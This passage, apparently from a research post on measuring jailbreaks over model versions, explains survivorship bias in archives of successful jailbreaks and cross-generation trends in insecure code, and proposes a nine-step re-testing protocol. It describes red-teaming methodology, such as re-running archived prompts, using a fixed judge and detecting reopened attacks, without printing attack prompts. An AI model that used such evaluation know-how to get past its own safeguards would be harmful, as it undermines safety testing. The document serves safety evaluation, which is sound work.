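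Old jailbreak scores are harder to reuse because a newer study will probably use a different judge. Maple and colleagues warned against comparing two versions of the MLCommons benchmark partly for this reason. A later tester can score the old responses again with the new judge if the original testers saved them. Otherwise, nobody can check or update the result once the provider withdraws the model. Open-weight models don't have this problem. Chang and colleagues published the judge's labels but not the responses, but because they also released the models, anyone can generate new responses.

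### Archives remember successes

People save and share jailbreaks that worked. This makes an archive a biased sample, and the bias can look like progress.

If 1,000 prompts each work 30% of the time, and users try each one once and post only the successes, they will post about 300. If a researcher later tries those 300 once each on the same, unchanged model, about 90 will work. The success rate will seem to have fallen from the archive's 100% to 30%, and the researcher might credit a patch, even though each prompt worked 30% of the time all along.

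The remedy is to rerun every archived prompt on the old version and use only the new results as the baseline. Chang and colleagues did something similar when they studied the most effective tenth of prompts for each model. They selected the prompts using half of the model's responses and measured their success on the other half, so lucky results in the first half couldn't inflate the score. On a model from another pretraining run with the same data, those prompts were only about 7% less successful. Many reliable jailbreaks must therefore have fallen just below the 90% threshold.

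Archives also leave out prompts that failed. In the example with three versions, two prompts worked for the first time on version 3. A test based on an archive from version 1's time would have missed them. This matters most for complicated jailbreaks that an old model couldn't follow and a more capable one can. To find new weaknesses as well as old ones, a tester needs to include prompts that failed on the first version.

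### Why two versions are too few

Comparing only two versions can't reveal a reopened attack, and it can also mislead about a trend. For example, in a study outside jailbreak research, Santos de Moura and colleagues gave 119 programming tasks to 32 models from seven families, 100 times each, and checked whether the programs worked and whether they were secure. They followed three successive generations of each family.

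One of the study's measures is the share of tasks for which a model, in 50 tries, produces at least one working program but none that is both working and secure. From the first generation to the second, this share rose by 7.4 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen models, 4.2 for Z.ai's and 3.6 for Moonshot's. In the third generation, it was back to about its original level or below. Comparing only the first two generations would therefore have suggested that the models were getting worse, while comparing only the first and third would have missed the temporary decline.

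The number of tries also mattered. With one try per task instead of 50, none of the three families got significantly worse in the second generation. Results from one try show how often a typical program is insecure, while results from 50 show whether a secure one is available at all, so both are worth publishing. A jailbreak study can likewise report the success rate of a single try or the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in many tries.

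The averages also hid cases where newer models did worse on a particular weakness. OpenAI's models improved greatly overall, but its newest ones were worse than GPT-4o at avoiding one type of memory error. A flaw that had almost disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Some of these results come from only one or two tasks, so they are weaker evidence than the overall trends.

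The study used ordinary programming requests, not attempts to get past a safeguard, so it can't show how often jailbreaks come back. Its lesson about study design applies directly to GPT-3.5, where PAIR's and TAP's success dips only in the November 2023 snapshot.

### A minimal protocol

The following steps would avoid most of these errors.

1. **Choose at least three versions.** Use dated snapshots, and include every version between the first and the last if possible. Record the settings and the dates of the tests, and alternate between versions during testing.
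2. **Choose the prompts and the rules in advance.** Include prompts that failed on the oldest version as well as archived successes. Decide before the test what counts as working, blocked and reopened.
3. **Measure the oldest version again.** Don't rely on the archive's claim that a prompt worked.
4. **Try each prompt at least 20 times on every version.** Keep the temperature the same, and leave a gap between the thresholds for "works" and "blocked".
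5. **Add two controls.** Ask the forbidden questions directly to find the baseline rate, and put harmless questions inside the templates to see whether the model refuses the template itself.
6. **Test one version three times.** The number of prompts that appear to reopen shows how many false reopenings to expect.
7. **Use one fixed judge for everything.** Save all the responses, score them together, and have people check a sample from each version, because the judge may make different errors on different versions.
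8. **Publish the pattern for each prompt, not just the average.** Group the prompts by template, since 100 questions inside one template are mostly a test of that template.
9. **Look for the cause only after confirming the change.** Reword the blocked prompts and run the attack method afresh on each version. Call the change a patch only if the developer confirms it or several related prompts change together in a way that retraining alone is unlikely to explain.

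For 100 prompts and three versions, steps 4 and 6 together require 10,000 responses. In 2024, Souly and colleagues could generate and score about 3,750 responses for less than a dollar with GPT-4o mini. Larger models cost much more, but a small research group can still afford a careful re-test of many of them.
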